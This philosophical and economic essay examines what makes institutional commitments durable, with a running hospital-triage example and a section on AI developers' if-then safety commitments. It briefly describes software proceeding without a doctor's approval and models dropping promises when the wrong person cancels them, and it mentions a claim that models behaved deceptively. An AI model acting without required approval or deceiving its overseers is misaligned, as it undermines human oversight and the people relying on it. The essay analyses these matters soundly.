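Engineers can use the idea of a promise without settling why promises bind. Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004 to describe computer networks too large and scattered for anyone to command reliably from the centre. He models such a network as a set of agents that each announce what they will do. An agent can be a person, a firm, a program or an electronic component, so "promise" has a much wider sense than usual. Bergstra and Burgess count the coloured bands on a resistor as a promise of its resistance. Each promise has a promiser, a promisee, a body that gives its subject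 and quantity, and a scope, meaning the agents that know about it.

The central rule of *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) is that an agent can promise only its own behaviour. By this rule, the director promised too much. She promised what clinicians would do, though they fall ill and resign, and she assumed that the vendor's software would keep proposing refusals. She could have promised what the hospital itself would do, such as roster two doctors at night and buy only software that reports everyone it keeps from getting a bed.

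Burgess handles dependence on others through conditional promises. The hospital promises the patient a review if the doctor carries it out, and also promises that it has arranged for the doctor to do so. The doctor makes matching promises to both. If a staffing agency supplies the doctor, the agency must make promises too, and in his model the number of promises needed for full assurance grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. Listing these promises is a good way to find gaps. The director's promise failed at such a gap, because the vendor had promised the hospital nothing about queues. Patients may still reasonably want the hospital to answer for the result, since it chose the vendor and they did not.

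In promise theory, promises are voluntary and local, so the promiser has all the information needed to notice when two of its promises conflict. Obligations come from outside sources such as laws, employers and professional codes. If one obligation requires the night doctor to review within the hour and another requires her to rest, she cannot resolve the conflict without going back to the people who imposed them. Bergstra and Burgess conclude that obligations, unlike promises, can be inconsistent, though they add that only the promiser can check its promises. Promisers often don't check, as in Burgess's own example of promising 100 seats to 150 passengers.

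Bergstra and Burgess accept that a promise may create an obligation, but deny that a promise is only an obligation. "I promise that I fed your cat" is about the past, so it cannot consist of a duty to act. They allow exceptions, such as a witness's promise to tell the truth, which cannot be fully understood without the idea of an obligation. Burgess (2026), in *Quantitative Promise Theory*, calls a promise "neither a guarantee, nor an obligation", and defines intent as a lasting bias in behaviour that appears as stable frequencies over many events. With this definition, outsiders could infer the hospital's intent from its records. If the share of reviews at the bedside falls from nearly all to one in ten and stays there, the hospital's intent has changed, even if the notice on the wall is still the same.

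Machine agents can assess people in the same way. Burgess warns that a program waiting for a person's approval may treat a slow reply as a broken promise and look elsewhere for its next step. Triage software, for example, could proceed without the doctor's approval.

An obvious objection is that this leaves the weaker party unprotected. Under what Burgess calls the Downstream Principle, the agent receiving a promise has the final say over the outcome, and if the provider lets it down, it has only "its own policy to blame". On this view, the agent should have arranged another provider, which a man with abdominal pain at one in the morning cannot do in a town with one hospital.

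Burgess's papers provide the basis for a reply. He separates causal responsibility, which depends on being free to go elsewhere, from moral responsibility, which he leaves to norms and the law, so he is not saying that the patient deserves what happens to him. He also describes how people can protect themselves. They can exchange promises in a contract that covers what happens after a breach, leave, keep a second provider in reserve, or check more often on those they distrust. He derives a rate of checking, v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk)/ρ), where V_R is the receiver's estimate of its own effort in accepting the promise, V_S its estimate of what the provider will deliver, "risk" the shortfall it chooses to tolerate, and ρ a weight for how involved it is. If the shortfall beyond what it tolerates is four times as large, the receiver checks twice as often. The formula rests on an analogy with kinetic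 energy, so its exact form probably matters less than the general relationship that a larger shortfall leads to more frequent checking.

Bergstra and Burgess add that an obligation protects nobody by itself, since a lawgiver cannot tell whether the people under a law have decided to obey it. They suggest getting a promise from those people as well. They also reconstruct obligations as promises made by whoever imposes them. On this reading, a regulator that requires timely reviews from hospitals is promising to treat each hospital as if it had promised timely reviews.

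The reply is persuasive about what gets a doctor to the bedside, but much less so about what the hospital owes the patient. A patient who is sick cannot bargain, leave or audit the logs, so the only protection on the list he can use is a regulator acting for him. The regulator will make the hospital keep its promise whether or not the hospital still agrees, which reintroduces obligation. Promise theory also lets a promiser withdraw a promise by making an incompatible one. Trust in the promiser would probably fall, but a hospital with no competitors can tolerate that.

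### Hobbes on releasing oneself

Thomas Hobbes thought that a promise one can withdraw in this way is no promise at all. In *Leviathan* he argues that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* quotes his conclusion that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". The argument has two premises:

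1. An undertaking does not bind anyone who can release himself from it at will.
2. Anyone who makes an undertaking only to himself can release himself from it at will.
3. So an undertaking made only to oneself does not bind.

Marcus Singer gave the modern version of the argument against duties to oneself in 1959. If I owe you five dollars, you have a right to the money and can release me from the debt. If I owe five dollars to myself, I can release myself, so it is hard to see how the debt binds me.

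The argument applies to promises made to other people as well as to private resolutions. If the director had added "we may change this at any time" to her promise to patients, the hospital would have had the sovereign's power of repeal, and the first premise would have applied to that promise.

Paul Schofield defends that premise with the image of a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Daniel Muñoz has a reply, which Schaab examines in *Binding Oneself*. Suppose you owe something to a friend who will always let you off if you ask. You still have a duty, and it counts against failing him without asking. Muñoz thinks a duty you can waive yourself similarly counts against breaking it without waiving it first. On this view, a hospital that may change its promise by posting a notice has still lost an option, because it may not drop the reviews before posting the notice.

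Schaab doubts that this is enough. In his example, a painter named Francis destroys his masterpiece because his brother has sneered at it, and then blames himself. If destroying the painting also released Francis from his duty to himself not to destroy it, he would have nothing to blame himself for. Schaab thinks the blame makes sense, and argues that duties to oneself can bind even though one can waive them. The lesson for institutions is more limited. If breaking an undertaking also cancels it, Hobbes is right and the undertaking excludes nothing, but the first premise is too strong when release requires a separate step beforehand.

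The separate step can also be burdensome. If the hospital must give six months' notice and hold a public hearing, it can still release itself, but hardly at will. Someone could object that the burden only deters, and that a hospital willing to accept it is as free as before. Hobbes could not easily make this objection, since he thought that a person's word gets its binding force from fear of the consequences of breaking it. The objection still has some force when the burden is so light that the hospital would accept it on any busy night.

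*Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2022) adds another limit: people can release themselves only if they do so autonomously. For an organisation, this would mean that a promise cannot lapse just because practice drifts. When the night doctor started clearing reviews from a screen in the third year, nobody with authority had decided to give up bedside examinations, so nobody had released the hospital from providing them.

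The second premise is true of someone who makes a resolution and tells nobody. Schofield disputes it even in that case, arguing that people can owe things to their future selves, whose consent they cannot yet obtain. This argument may work for a smoker with a duty to protect his later health, but it is little use to the hospital, because the hospital's future self is the director's reluctant successor, who would grant the release at once.

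Other people's reliance on a commitment offers a better solution. Suppose the hospital adopts the four-hour rule purely for itself but publishes it, and a neighbouring town closes its emergency ward because of it. The rule is then, in effect, no longer addressed only to the hospital. Scanlon and Thomson would both see a reason for the hospital to answer to the people who relied on the rule, though it may owe them a warning and time to adjust rather than ten years of reviews.

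The hospital can also give someone else the power to release it from its commitment. A patient who would rather go home can release the hospital from reviewing her own case, but not anyone else's. For that, the hospital needs a body, such as an elected patients' council, that can speak for patients, including those not yet born. If the director appoints the council and can dismiss it, she still has a way to get the hospital released.

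### What makes a commitment durable

A narrower form of Hobbes's argument holds. A promise does not bind if whoever made it can cancel it alone, when tempted, by the same act that would otherwise have broken it. A promise meant to last ten years also cannot depend on nothing changing, so it needs a way to be revised that is distinct from breaking it and that whoever made it cannot use on impulse.

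As a working definition, a durable commitment is one that still guides action after interests, information or staff have changed, and that changes only through a procedure it sets out.

Raz's exclusionary reasons help explain how a commitment guides action. When the successor wants the money for something else, the promise gives her a reason to disregard that wish. Evidence in the eighth year that the software outperforms the doctors is more serious. She should not act on it by herself either, but it is a good reason to start the procedure for changing the promise.

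Lasting a long time does not by itself make a commitment durable. A rule that stands for thirty years because nobody wanted to break it has not been tested. If a new law requires the reviews, the hospital may continue them without considering its promise. A commitment can remain durable when its content changes. If the patients' council agrees after a hearing that the software may clear sprained wrists alone, the hospital has still kept its commitment. One late review does not end the commitment either, provided the hospital treats it as a breach and answers for it.

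The director's promise includes no way to change it. When doctors and patients start to argue in the eighth year about what a review is for, the hospital must either continue exactly as before or break the promise.

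## Why commitments weaken with time

The hospital may want to break its promise long before the eighth year, even if nobody there has learned anything new or changed their mind. The best plan to announce can stop being the best plan to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Economists call this time inconsistency. A director can therefore make a promise in good faith and still have reason to expect that the hospital will break it.

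### The flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build houses there, and says it will not build dams to protect any that are built. If people believed this, they would build somewhere else. But they can see that once the houses are up, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build, and the army's engineers then build dams and levees. The government has made a sensible decision at each stage but ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid.

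Patents raise the same problem. Once a firm has invented a drug, the public benefits most if every other firm may copy it, but if a government always allowed this, firms would invent few new drugs. Kydland and Prescott observe that hardly anyone would take such a policy seriously. People instead ask how long a patent should last, so they are comparing rules and taking into account the effects on future inventors.

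The general case has two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ what people do, and S the welfare of society. People choose x₁ partly by predicting π₂. A government that fixes π₂ in advance can take account of this. If it waits, x₁ is already in the past, and its calculation leaves out the term

∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁).

The part before the bracket measures how strongly people's early choices respond to the policy they expect. The part inside measures how much those choices matter, both directly and through their effect on what people do later. Waiting is harmless only if one of the two parts is zero, and neither is zero in the flood plain example.

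Commitments can weaken with time even when the government is neither short-sighted nor selfish. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that complaints about greedy despots or divided societies are easy to understand, but it was surprising that trouble arises even when all households are identical. The problem also arises when people can only partly predict policy.

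Kydland and Prescott conclude that control theory, the mathematics behind devices like the thermostat, is the wrong tool for economic planning. A thermostat works because a room's temperature does not depend on expectations about what the boiler will do. Patients change their behavior according to what they expect a hospital to do, so its director cannot control them in the same way.

"Rules Rather than Discretion", by Kydland and Prescott, recommends that policymakers follow rules, preferably simple ones, so that everyone notices a departure. It also recommends making the rules slow to change except in emergencies, for instance by having Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. This is also good advice for a director who makes commitments about an automated system, but someone still has to decide what counts as an emergency, and a person who wants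 to escape the rule will be inclined to see one.

### A promise worth making and not worth keeping

The same thing can happen to the hospital's promise in a single winter. Suppose that patients who trust the hospital come in early, when they are cheaper to treat, which saves the hospital 10 units of money. In one winter out of five, so many doctors are home with flu that the hospital must spend 40 on agency doctors to review refusals on time. If the hospital will keep its promise, making it is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 on average, so the director should make it.

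By the time the flu arrives, the patients have already come in early, so the hospital has its gain of 10 and cannot lose it. Breaking the promise would now save it 40, so it will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost more than 40 in fines, lawsuits or lost goodwill.

If a breach cost only 15, a hospital that fooled its patients could expect to make 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7, more than the 2 it would make by being reliable. But patients who know these figures will not be fooled. In the four ordinary winters the hospital would review refusals on time anyway, so the promise gives them something extra only in the fifth, when they can expect the hospital to break it. They therefore don't trust the hospital from the start, and it makes neither the 7 nor the 2. The hospital would be better off if somebody could fine it 45 for a breach, because patients would then believe the promise and the hospital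 would never have to pay the fine.

The director's sincerity affects this calculation only if it changes what the hospital will do in the flu winter. She may be sincere and still be unable to show patients that the hospital will spend the 40.

### What reputation can do

Without a fine, the hospital may keep its promise because it wants patients to trust it next year. Let b be what their trust is worth each year, after subtracting what the hospital expects to spend on keeping the promise. Let d be the weight it gives to next year compared with this one, so that d = 0.9 means that 100 next year counts as 90 today. If a breach destroys trust for good, the hospital loses bd next year, bd² the year after, and so on. These losses add up to bd/(1 − d), and keeping the promise pays when

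b × d/(1 − d) ≥ the cost of complying now.

Suppose b = 5 and keeping the promise costs 40. If d = 0.9, future trust is worth 5 × 0.9/0.1 = 45 and the hospital keeps its promise, but if d = 0.85, trust is worth only 5 × 0.85/0.15 = 28.3 and the hospital breaks it. The break-even point is about 0.89, so slightly more impatient management is enough to make a reliable hospital unreliable. The flu promise is even harder to sustain, because it is worth only 2 a year on average. If the hospital repeated it every winter, d would have to be about 0.95.

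This reasoning depends on patients noticing the breach. Often they can't, because they don't know when the four hours began. If they notice only four breaches in five, the expected loss at d = 0.9 falls from 45 to 36, which is less than the 40 the hospital saves.

The formula also depends on the relationship continuing, because it adds up losses forever, but the director promised ten years. If trust in the promise is worth nothing after that, a hospital facing the flu in the first year has nine later years of trust at stake, worth only 27.6 at d = 0.9. In the tenth year, it has nothing at stake. A ten-year promise therefore needs outside support, such as patients who would distrust the hospital's next promise too.

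Managers may also leave an organization that continues without them. Suppose a director gives next year a weight of 0.95, has a one-in-ten chance of leaving each year, and cares only about what happens while she is in charge. Her effective d is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so future trust is worth about 29 to her, compared with 95 for a director who was sure of staying.

Finally, the figures leave out the effect of competition. If keeping the promise also meant losing business worth 10 to a competitor, the cost would rise to 50, and even the hospital with d = 0.9 would break the promise.

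### Rivals

The hospital has no competitor in its town, but its software vendor has one. Suppose the two vendors have each promised to test every update for three months before release. The first to release an update wins customers. Each cell of the table lists vendor A's payoff, then vendor B's.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by testing and 3 by rushing, so A prefers to test. If B rushes, A gets nothing by testing and 2 by rushing, so A prefers to rush. B faces the same payoffs. Each would test if the other did, but they can both end up rushing and getting 2 each because neither is sure the other will test.

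If A thinks B will test with probability p, testing is worth 4p to A and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so testing is better when p is above two-thirds. Even a false rumour that B is cutting corners could be enough to make A rush, and B would then have good reason to rush too.

A growing market can also weaken the promises. If rushing while the other vendor tests becomes worth 3.5, each vendor needs to be 80 per cent sure that the other will test before testing is worthwhile. If it becomes worth 5, trust no longer helps, because each vendor does better by rushing whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people often assume describes every race. In the original table the vendors need only reassurance, but in the dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.

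Vendors can word their promises to handle this risk in different ways. In a unilateral promise, A commits to testing regardless of what B does. This can work well in the original table, because if B believes A, B's best reply is to test too. But if B rushes anyway, A gets 0 by keeping its promise and 2 by breaking it, so the promise is time-inconsistent in the same way as the hospital's. In the dilemma version, if B believed the promise, it would exploit it by rushing.

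In a reciprocal promise, vendors A and B each agree to keep testing for as long as the other does. This promise is easier to keep because neither vendor will be the only one testing for long. However, each has to be able to see whether the other is still testing. If A wrongly concludes that B has stopped, A can stop too, which then releases B.

An industry-wide promise covers every vendor, including the third vendor who would otherwise take customers from the first two, but it is fragile if each firm's restraint depends on everyone else's. Suppose there are ten vendors, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, and a single vendor that rushes can spoil the outcome for the rest. The probability that all nine of a vendor's competitors test is then 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent. With the payoffs in the table, that is too low to justify testing, even though each vendor is very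 reliable.

Companies can sign a promise together without making it industry-wide in this sense. Those that made the Seoul pledge in 2024 each promised to keep risks below their own thresholds, so the pledge looks more like a set of unilateral promises. A company that signs such a pledge may later say that its restraint is pointless while others continue, as Anthropic has argued about its safety framework.

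### Ulysses and the value of keeping options open

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs to be released. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard picture of self-binding. In *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster (2000) writes that people bind themselves against passion, changes in their preferences and time inconsistency. They remove options, make them more expensive or slower to reach, or keep themselves from learning that the options exist. The hospital's software lock removes an option, a fine would make one more expensive, and a notice period would make one slower to reach.

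Many writers have applied the story of Ulysses to politics. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster's chapter on constitutions, quotes Spinoza, who compared Ulysses with kings who tell their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks the law. Elster came to think that he had taken the comparison too seriously, partly because the historian Jens Arup Seip remarked that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* argues instead that the comparison's main flaw is that Ulysses was already a single decision-maker with an obedient crew when he gave the order, whereas a people writing a constitution may have no such leader.

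Seip's remark is too sweeping. Kydland and Prescott describe a majority of workers who control policy and might rationally adopt a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth. The workers would benefit from binding themselves in this way, because capitalists whose wealth was safe would save and invest more, and wages would rise.

But his remark fits the director quite well. She gets the credit for the promise now, and her successor will have to find the money for it. A hospital is more like Ulysses than a nation is, because its management can speak for it, but the director bound by the promise in the eighth year will not be the one who made it.

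Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who told them to tie him up or the one who begs to be released. They can tell because everyone knows in advance what the song does to people. When the successor asks to drop the reviews, her staff have no such knowledge to guide them. She may be giving in to budget pressure, or she may have learned something that the first director could not have known. Ivanov (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency, Commitment, and Welfare in Strategic Settings*, finds it ambiguous whether, for a person choosing alone, the choice she commits to is better than the one she makes in the moment. He argues that this ambiguity can be resolved when several such people interact strategically.

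### How much freedom to leave

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, ask how much freedom someone should leave to a later self who will be better informed but also tempted. In their model, a person divides a fixed sum between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. Just before deciding, she learns how much she needs the money now, a number θ that averages 1 and that nobody else can observe. When planning ahead, she values the outcome at θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the satisfaction she gets from spending and from savings. When she decides, she values it at θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1, so she gives too little weight to her savings. The strength of the temptation is 1 − β.

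She should settle everything in advance if she would learn nothing new, and leave every option open if she felt no temptation. If an outsider could verify θ, a contract could specify what to do for each value, and she would have no trade-off to make. The trade-off arises when she has both temptation and private information, because only she knows the need and she is inclined to exaggerate it.

Amador and colleagues show that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings that binds when θ is high. Suppose, for example, that θ is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and β is 0.8. When tempted, someone whose true need is θ acts like an untempted person whose need is θ/0.8. If her need is 1, she acts as if it were 1.25, which is within the possible range, but if her need is above 1.2, she acts as if it were above 1.5, which is outside that range. No possible need would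 justify her choice in the second case, so there is no case for allowing it.

The limit should in fact bind somewhat earlier. The cut-off θₚ satisfies

θₚ/β = the average of θ among all cases at or above θₚ.

In the example the cut-off is 1, because 1/0.8 = 1.25, which is also the average of the needs between 1 and 1.5. She chooses freely when her need is below 1. Half the time it is above 1, and then the limit binds and she gets the same amount however great her need. With a weaker temptation, β = 0.9, the cut-off rises to about 1.23 and the limit binds only 27 per cent of the time.

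A simple minimum, with no other rules, is the best arrangement only if greater needs do not become rarer too abruptly. Formally, F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) must not fall as θ rises towards the cut-off, where F(θ) is the share of cases with a need up to θ and f(θ) is their density. At β = 0.8, the density may fall by at most about 6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in need. If it falls faster, the planner can do better by also forbidding some options in the middle of the range, and may even do better by offering an option that wastes money. When temptation is mild, the condition holds for nearly any distribution.

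The model also assumes that need has a maximum. If it has none, and extreme needs are common enough, the best policy can be to impose no limit at all. This is a reason to be wary of rigid promises about a technology whose worst case nobody can describe.

Amador and colleagues apply their result to a government that knows more than its citizens about the value of public services but likes spending more than they do. Under the same condition, the best constitution is a cap on spending. The four-hour limit on reviews is a similar rule. It lets the night doctor take twenty minutes or three hours, as the case requires, but prevents managers who want to save on doctors from letting reviews take all night. The model also predicts that reviews on many different nights will take exactly the time allowed, which is roughly what happened when the doctor began clearing proposals in the last five minutes.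 But the model covers only limits on time, so the hospital would need a separate rule about what she does at the bedside.

Outsiders can verify a coach crash but not ordinary busyness. The model therefore implies that the hospital should list such events as exceptions in its promise and keep the limit for pressures that only its managers can see.

The result extends to several periods if each period's need is independent of the last. Halac and Yared drop that assumption in their study of governments that overspend, where economic shocks persist from one period to the next. The hospital is closer to their case, since a shortage of doctors this winter makes a shortage next winter more likely.

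### Which changes justify a change of course

A promise can weaken because interests, information, people or rivals have changed, and the excuse often sounds the same whichever it is.

In the flu winter, the hospital would now rather save 40 than review refusals on time. This change in interest cannot justify dropping the promise, because the director knew such winters would come, and patients gave their trust on the understanding that the hospital would bear the burden of keeping it then. The hospital has learned that this is a flu winter, but it has learned nothing new about whether reviews protect people.

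New information can justify changing course if it bears on the promise's purpose. Suppose a study finds that hurried reviews at night send home more people who needed a bed than the software alone would have. The hospital would have to take that seriously. But the managers who report the finding also save money by acting on it, so outsiders should ask whether they would have accepted equally good evidence for hiring more doctors. Further studies will not settle a dispute about values, such as the one in the eighth year, and the patients to whom the hospital made the promise have a better claim to decide it than the managers do.

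A new director can object that she never agreed to the hospital's promise. Thomas Jefferson raised a similar objection to constitutions, which he thought should expire with the generation that made them. The objection is serious when made for citizens born under a constitution, but weak for a director who applied for the job and could have read the promise first. The hospital made the promise, and it is still the same hospital. If the patients have changed and want something different, that may be a reason to release the hospital from its promise, but the hospital cannot release itself.

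A vendor can justify changing course because of its rivals' behavior if its promise was openly reciprocal and the rivals have stopped keeping their side. A vendor that promised unilaterally accepted the risk that its competitor would rush and take its customers. It has a better argument for changing course if its restraint no longer protects anyone, for instance because every hospital has already switched to the untested product. That argument rests on new information and needs evidence, since one more vendor rushing may still put more patients at risk.

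In practice these reasons occur together, as they do for the successor in the eighth year. The evidence about the software could justify a change even though her budget can't, so someone with no stake in the budget should judge that evidence.

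## The parts of a well-specified commitment

To judge whether the successor may drop the reviews, one first needs to know what the hospital promised, but the director's wording leaves much of that open. Computer scientists faced the same problem when they designed programs that make deals for different owners. These programs cannot inspect each other's reasoning, so they need promises whose terms they can check from the outside.

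### The formal account

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The committer x owes the beneficiary y the condition p, and G is the group whose norms apply and which settles disputes between them. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, a study of promises made by chatbots, leave out the group and add timing and release:

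c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

Once the trigger φ holds, x owes y the action α within the time window δ, unless ρ releases x. In the case of the man with abdominal pain, x is the hospital and y is the man. The trigger φ is the software's proposal to refuse him a bed, α is a clinician's review, and δ is four hours. The director did not specify ρ or name anyone to settle disputes.

Singh wants people to judge p by the state of the world, not the committer's state of mind. He distinguishes a promise to make the sky green from a promise to make it appear green to the beneficiary. In the same way, a review differs from the signature that the hospital's lock checks for.

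### The life of a commitment

*Tosca* (2017), a paper on commitments between programs, uses a purchase to show how a commitment can end. A merchant creates a commitment by quoting a price. If the customer pays within ten units of time, the merchant must ship within five units of the payment. If the customer pays at time 7, for example, the merchant satisfies the commitment by shipping at time 11 and violates it by not having shipped by time 12. If the customer does not pay within the ten units, the commitment expires and the merchant has done nothing wrong.

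The hospital's records showed no breaches after the redesign in the third year because every patient's commitment expired when the patient left, before any review fell due.

A release ends a commitment without counting as either success or failure, and in Singh's account only the beneficiary or the group can grant one. A committer can also cancel, subject to a cancellation policy. If the policy is "true", the committer may cancel at will, and Hobbes thought such a commitment did not bind. If it is "false", the committer may never cancel. Singh finds the cases in between more interesting, such as a policy that lets the committer cancel one commitment only together with another. Under the stricter rule in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002), only the beneficiary can cancel.

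Programs that make promises need to be told these rules. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six language models in scripted office chats. The model promised a colleague (the beneficiary) that it would do something, such as book a room, and somebody later called it off. Without a stated policy, two of the more capable models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol, dropped the promise in 89 and 83 per cent of runs when another colleague directly told them to, and even more often when the beneficiary's manager did. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made the opposite mistake and went ahead with the task in 69 per cent of runs after the beneficiary had cancelled.

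Adding one paragraph on who may cancel a promise raised gpt-6.1-sol's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, but the small models still carried out cancelled promises. Four of the five models that kept a running record of each promise stopped doing this. A hospital should therefore write down who can release it from a commitment and record each release. Otherwise a night doctor may skip a review because the chief executive told her to, even though the chief executive, who outranks her, has no power to release the hospital from what it owes a patient.

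The beneficiary can also assign a commitment to somebody else, or a new committer can take over the work. In the second case, the original committer "remains ultimately responsible", according to Singh's course slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019). The new committer has to agree because, as in promise theory, nobody can commit another person. Fornara and Colombetti treat a request as a "precommitment", which becomes a commitment only when it is accepted. If a staffing agency accepts the night reviews and its doctor fails to arrive, the agency has broken its promise to the hospital, and the hospital has broken its promise to the patient.

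Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) built such chains among AI agents in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. They number each version of the terms, and a new version takes effect only when both sides agree to it. A commitment changes state only after an agent has verified the evidence. Teams of agents run this way scored up to 18.7 points higher on task performance than teams using other methods of coordination, though this result is for the whole design and is weak evidence for any single rule. The rule on evidence is still useful to the hospital. If the log for one night is missing, nobody has shown whether the hospital kept its promise, so an assessor needs a third category for such nights, besides kept and broken.

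### What the director left undefined

Written in this form, the director's sentence contains two commitments. The first applies whenever the software proposes a refusal, and requires a review within four hours. The second applies throughout the ten years, and forbids refusing anyone on the software's output alone.

"Review" could mean examining the patient at the bedside, reading the notes, or glancing at the screen. "Refused" clearly covers a man whom a nurse sends home, but it is less clear whether it covers a woman told to come back in the morning, a patient sent to a hospital forty miles away, or a father who waited in the queue until he gave up.

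"On the output alone" is the hardest of the three to define. If the doctor reads only the software's score and signs the refusal, the hospital can say that the output was not the only cause, because a person took part. But if she would have signed whatever the score was based on, she added nothing to it. A workable definition would require her to record at least one finding of her own that the software did not supply, such as where the pain is.

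### Achievement and maintenance

Fornara and Colombetti give each commitment a period and a mode. The mode determines whether the content has to become true at some moment in the period (an achievement commitment) or stay true throughout (a maintenance commitment). An achievement commitment can be satisfied early but is violated only at the deadline. If the doctor examines the man at two o'clock, the hospital has kept its promise to him, but if she hasn't come by four, the hospital has not yet broken it. A maintenance commitment can be violated on any day but is satisfied only when the period ends. In the sixth year of its ten-year promise, the hospital can truthfully say only that it has not broken the promise so far.

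The result is also final in their system. One unreviewed refusal in the second year would violate the ten-year commitment for good, and on paper the hospital would have nothing left to keep for the other eight years. Since the hospital will probably fail at least once, this is a serious fault in the wording. The hospital can avoid it by making a separate promise to each patient, so that breaking one leaves the others in force, or by promising to restore the safeguard within a stated time whenever it fails.

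Beneficiaries can sometimes detect a problem before the deadline. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) treats steps that do not serve a commitment as a sign that the committer may be abandoning it, and lets the beneficiary set how much deviation to tolerate. A rota for next month with no night doctor would be such a sign, but not yet a breach, because the hospital could still hire one.

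### Outcomes, actions, procedures and disclosure

What counts as evidence also depends on what kind of thing the committer has promised.

If the hospital promises an outcome, such as that nobody who needs a bed will go home without one, patients have to show what happened afterwards. If a man is readmitted the next day with a burst appendix, that is good evidence, but somebody must still judge whether he needed a bed when he left. The hospital may also break this promise through bad luck, or keep it through good luck without examining anyone.

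If a commitment is to perform an action, such as examining a patient within four hours, one patient's record can show a breach. That record has to come from something the doctor cannot fill in from her desk, such as a bedside terminal.

A hospital might make a promise about procedure, such as testing each new version of its software on old cases and hearing from patients before switching to it. Dates and meeting minutes show whether the hospital skipped a step. It keeps this promise if it follows every step, even if it then picks bad software.

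Finally, the hospital can promise to disclose information, for instance by publishing the number of proposed refusals and late reviews every quarter. Anyone can see that a report is missing, but showing that a report is false requires access to the underlying records.

Patients care most about the outcome, even though the hospital has less control over it than over its own actions and disclosures. The best commitment is probably a promise of action backed by a promise to publish figures that help patients check the action. The hospital can add an outcome target, and missing it would be a warning that the reviews are not working.

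### If-then commitments

The if-then commitments in AI developers' safety frameworks share a form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through an example about chemical and biological weapons.

The trigger, or "tripwire", is a model's ability to advise a malicious novice well enough that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The primer suggests a chance above 10 per cent, for a novice with a college education, no expert knowledge, and perhaps $50,000 and six months.

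Developers can't directly measure how much a model helps novices build weapons, because that would require novices to build them. They can instead set novices laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or record human experts advising novices and see whether the model answers the same questions as well. Most developers in 2024 used cheaper tests, such as sets of biology questions. These are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly is probably below the tripwire, but one that does well may not be above it. The primer therefore recommends a buffer, which means requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire. How to choose a buffer when test results contain errors is a separate problem.

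The example has two safeguards. The first must reliably stop determined users from getting the advice out of the model, and the second must make it highly unlikely that terrorists can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A dedicated team tests the first safeguard by attacking the model, and approves it only if the attacks fail.

As a fallback, a developer without these safeguards must not deploy the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear. The length of the pause depends on the buffer between the warning and the tripwire. If models take four months to get from one to the other, and the safeguards take six months to build, a developer that starts building at the warning must pause for two months.

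*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as behaviour that looks deceptive. It claims that models have since met or nearly met all of them, and concludes that companies should pause because nobody knows which safeguards are appropriate. No company made these commitments, so none has broken them, and an author who picks triggers in hindsight can pick ones that have already been met. But the exercise is a fair warning against drafting a commitment without specifying the safeguards. The developer then promises only a delay, which is the part it will face the most pressure to abandon.

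The primer acknowledges that the form suits discrete, preventable catastrophes and fits badly where harm builds up from many small incidents, as most harm at the hospital would. The hospital could still use the form for updates, by committing that if a new version wrongly proposes refusing more than one test patient in fifty, the old version will stay in use until the vendor has fixed the fault.

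### Stated and unstated escape clauses

The primer also suggests that early voluntary commitments may include an escape clause, which lets a developer stop complying if someone outside the commitment is close to building more capable models. If R is that situation, the clause changes the developer's promise from Y whenever X occurs to Y whenever X occurs and R does not.

The difference is large if X and R tend to occur together, which is likely when several companies are racing. Suppose models reach the tripwire ten times, and a rival is close behind in eight of those cases. Readers of the plain promise expect safeguards all ten times, but a developer that privately intends to use the clause will provide them only twice, which readers could not have worked out from the published text.

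For the hospital, the equivalent would be an unspoken "unless we are very short of doctors". With that exception, the promise would not apply in the flu winter, the only winter when it gives patients anything extra.

An openly stated escape clause narrows a commitment but keeps it honest. Patients can plan around the clause and object to it before they rely on the hospital. The clause also needs its own trigger and someone to judge whether that trigger has been met. Whether a developer is "close to building more capable models" is a matter of opinion, and if only the developer's opinion counts, the clause nearly lets it cancel the commitment whenever it chooses.

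### Promises that nobody could keep

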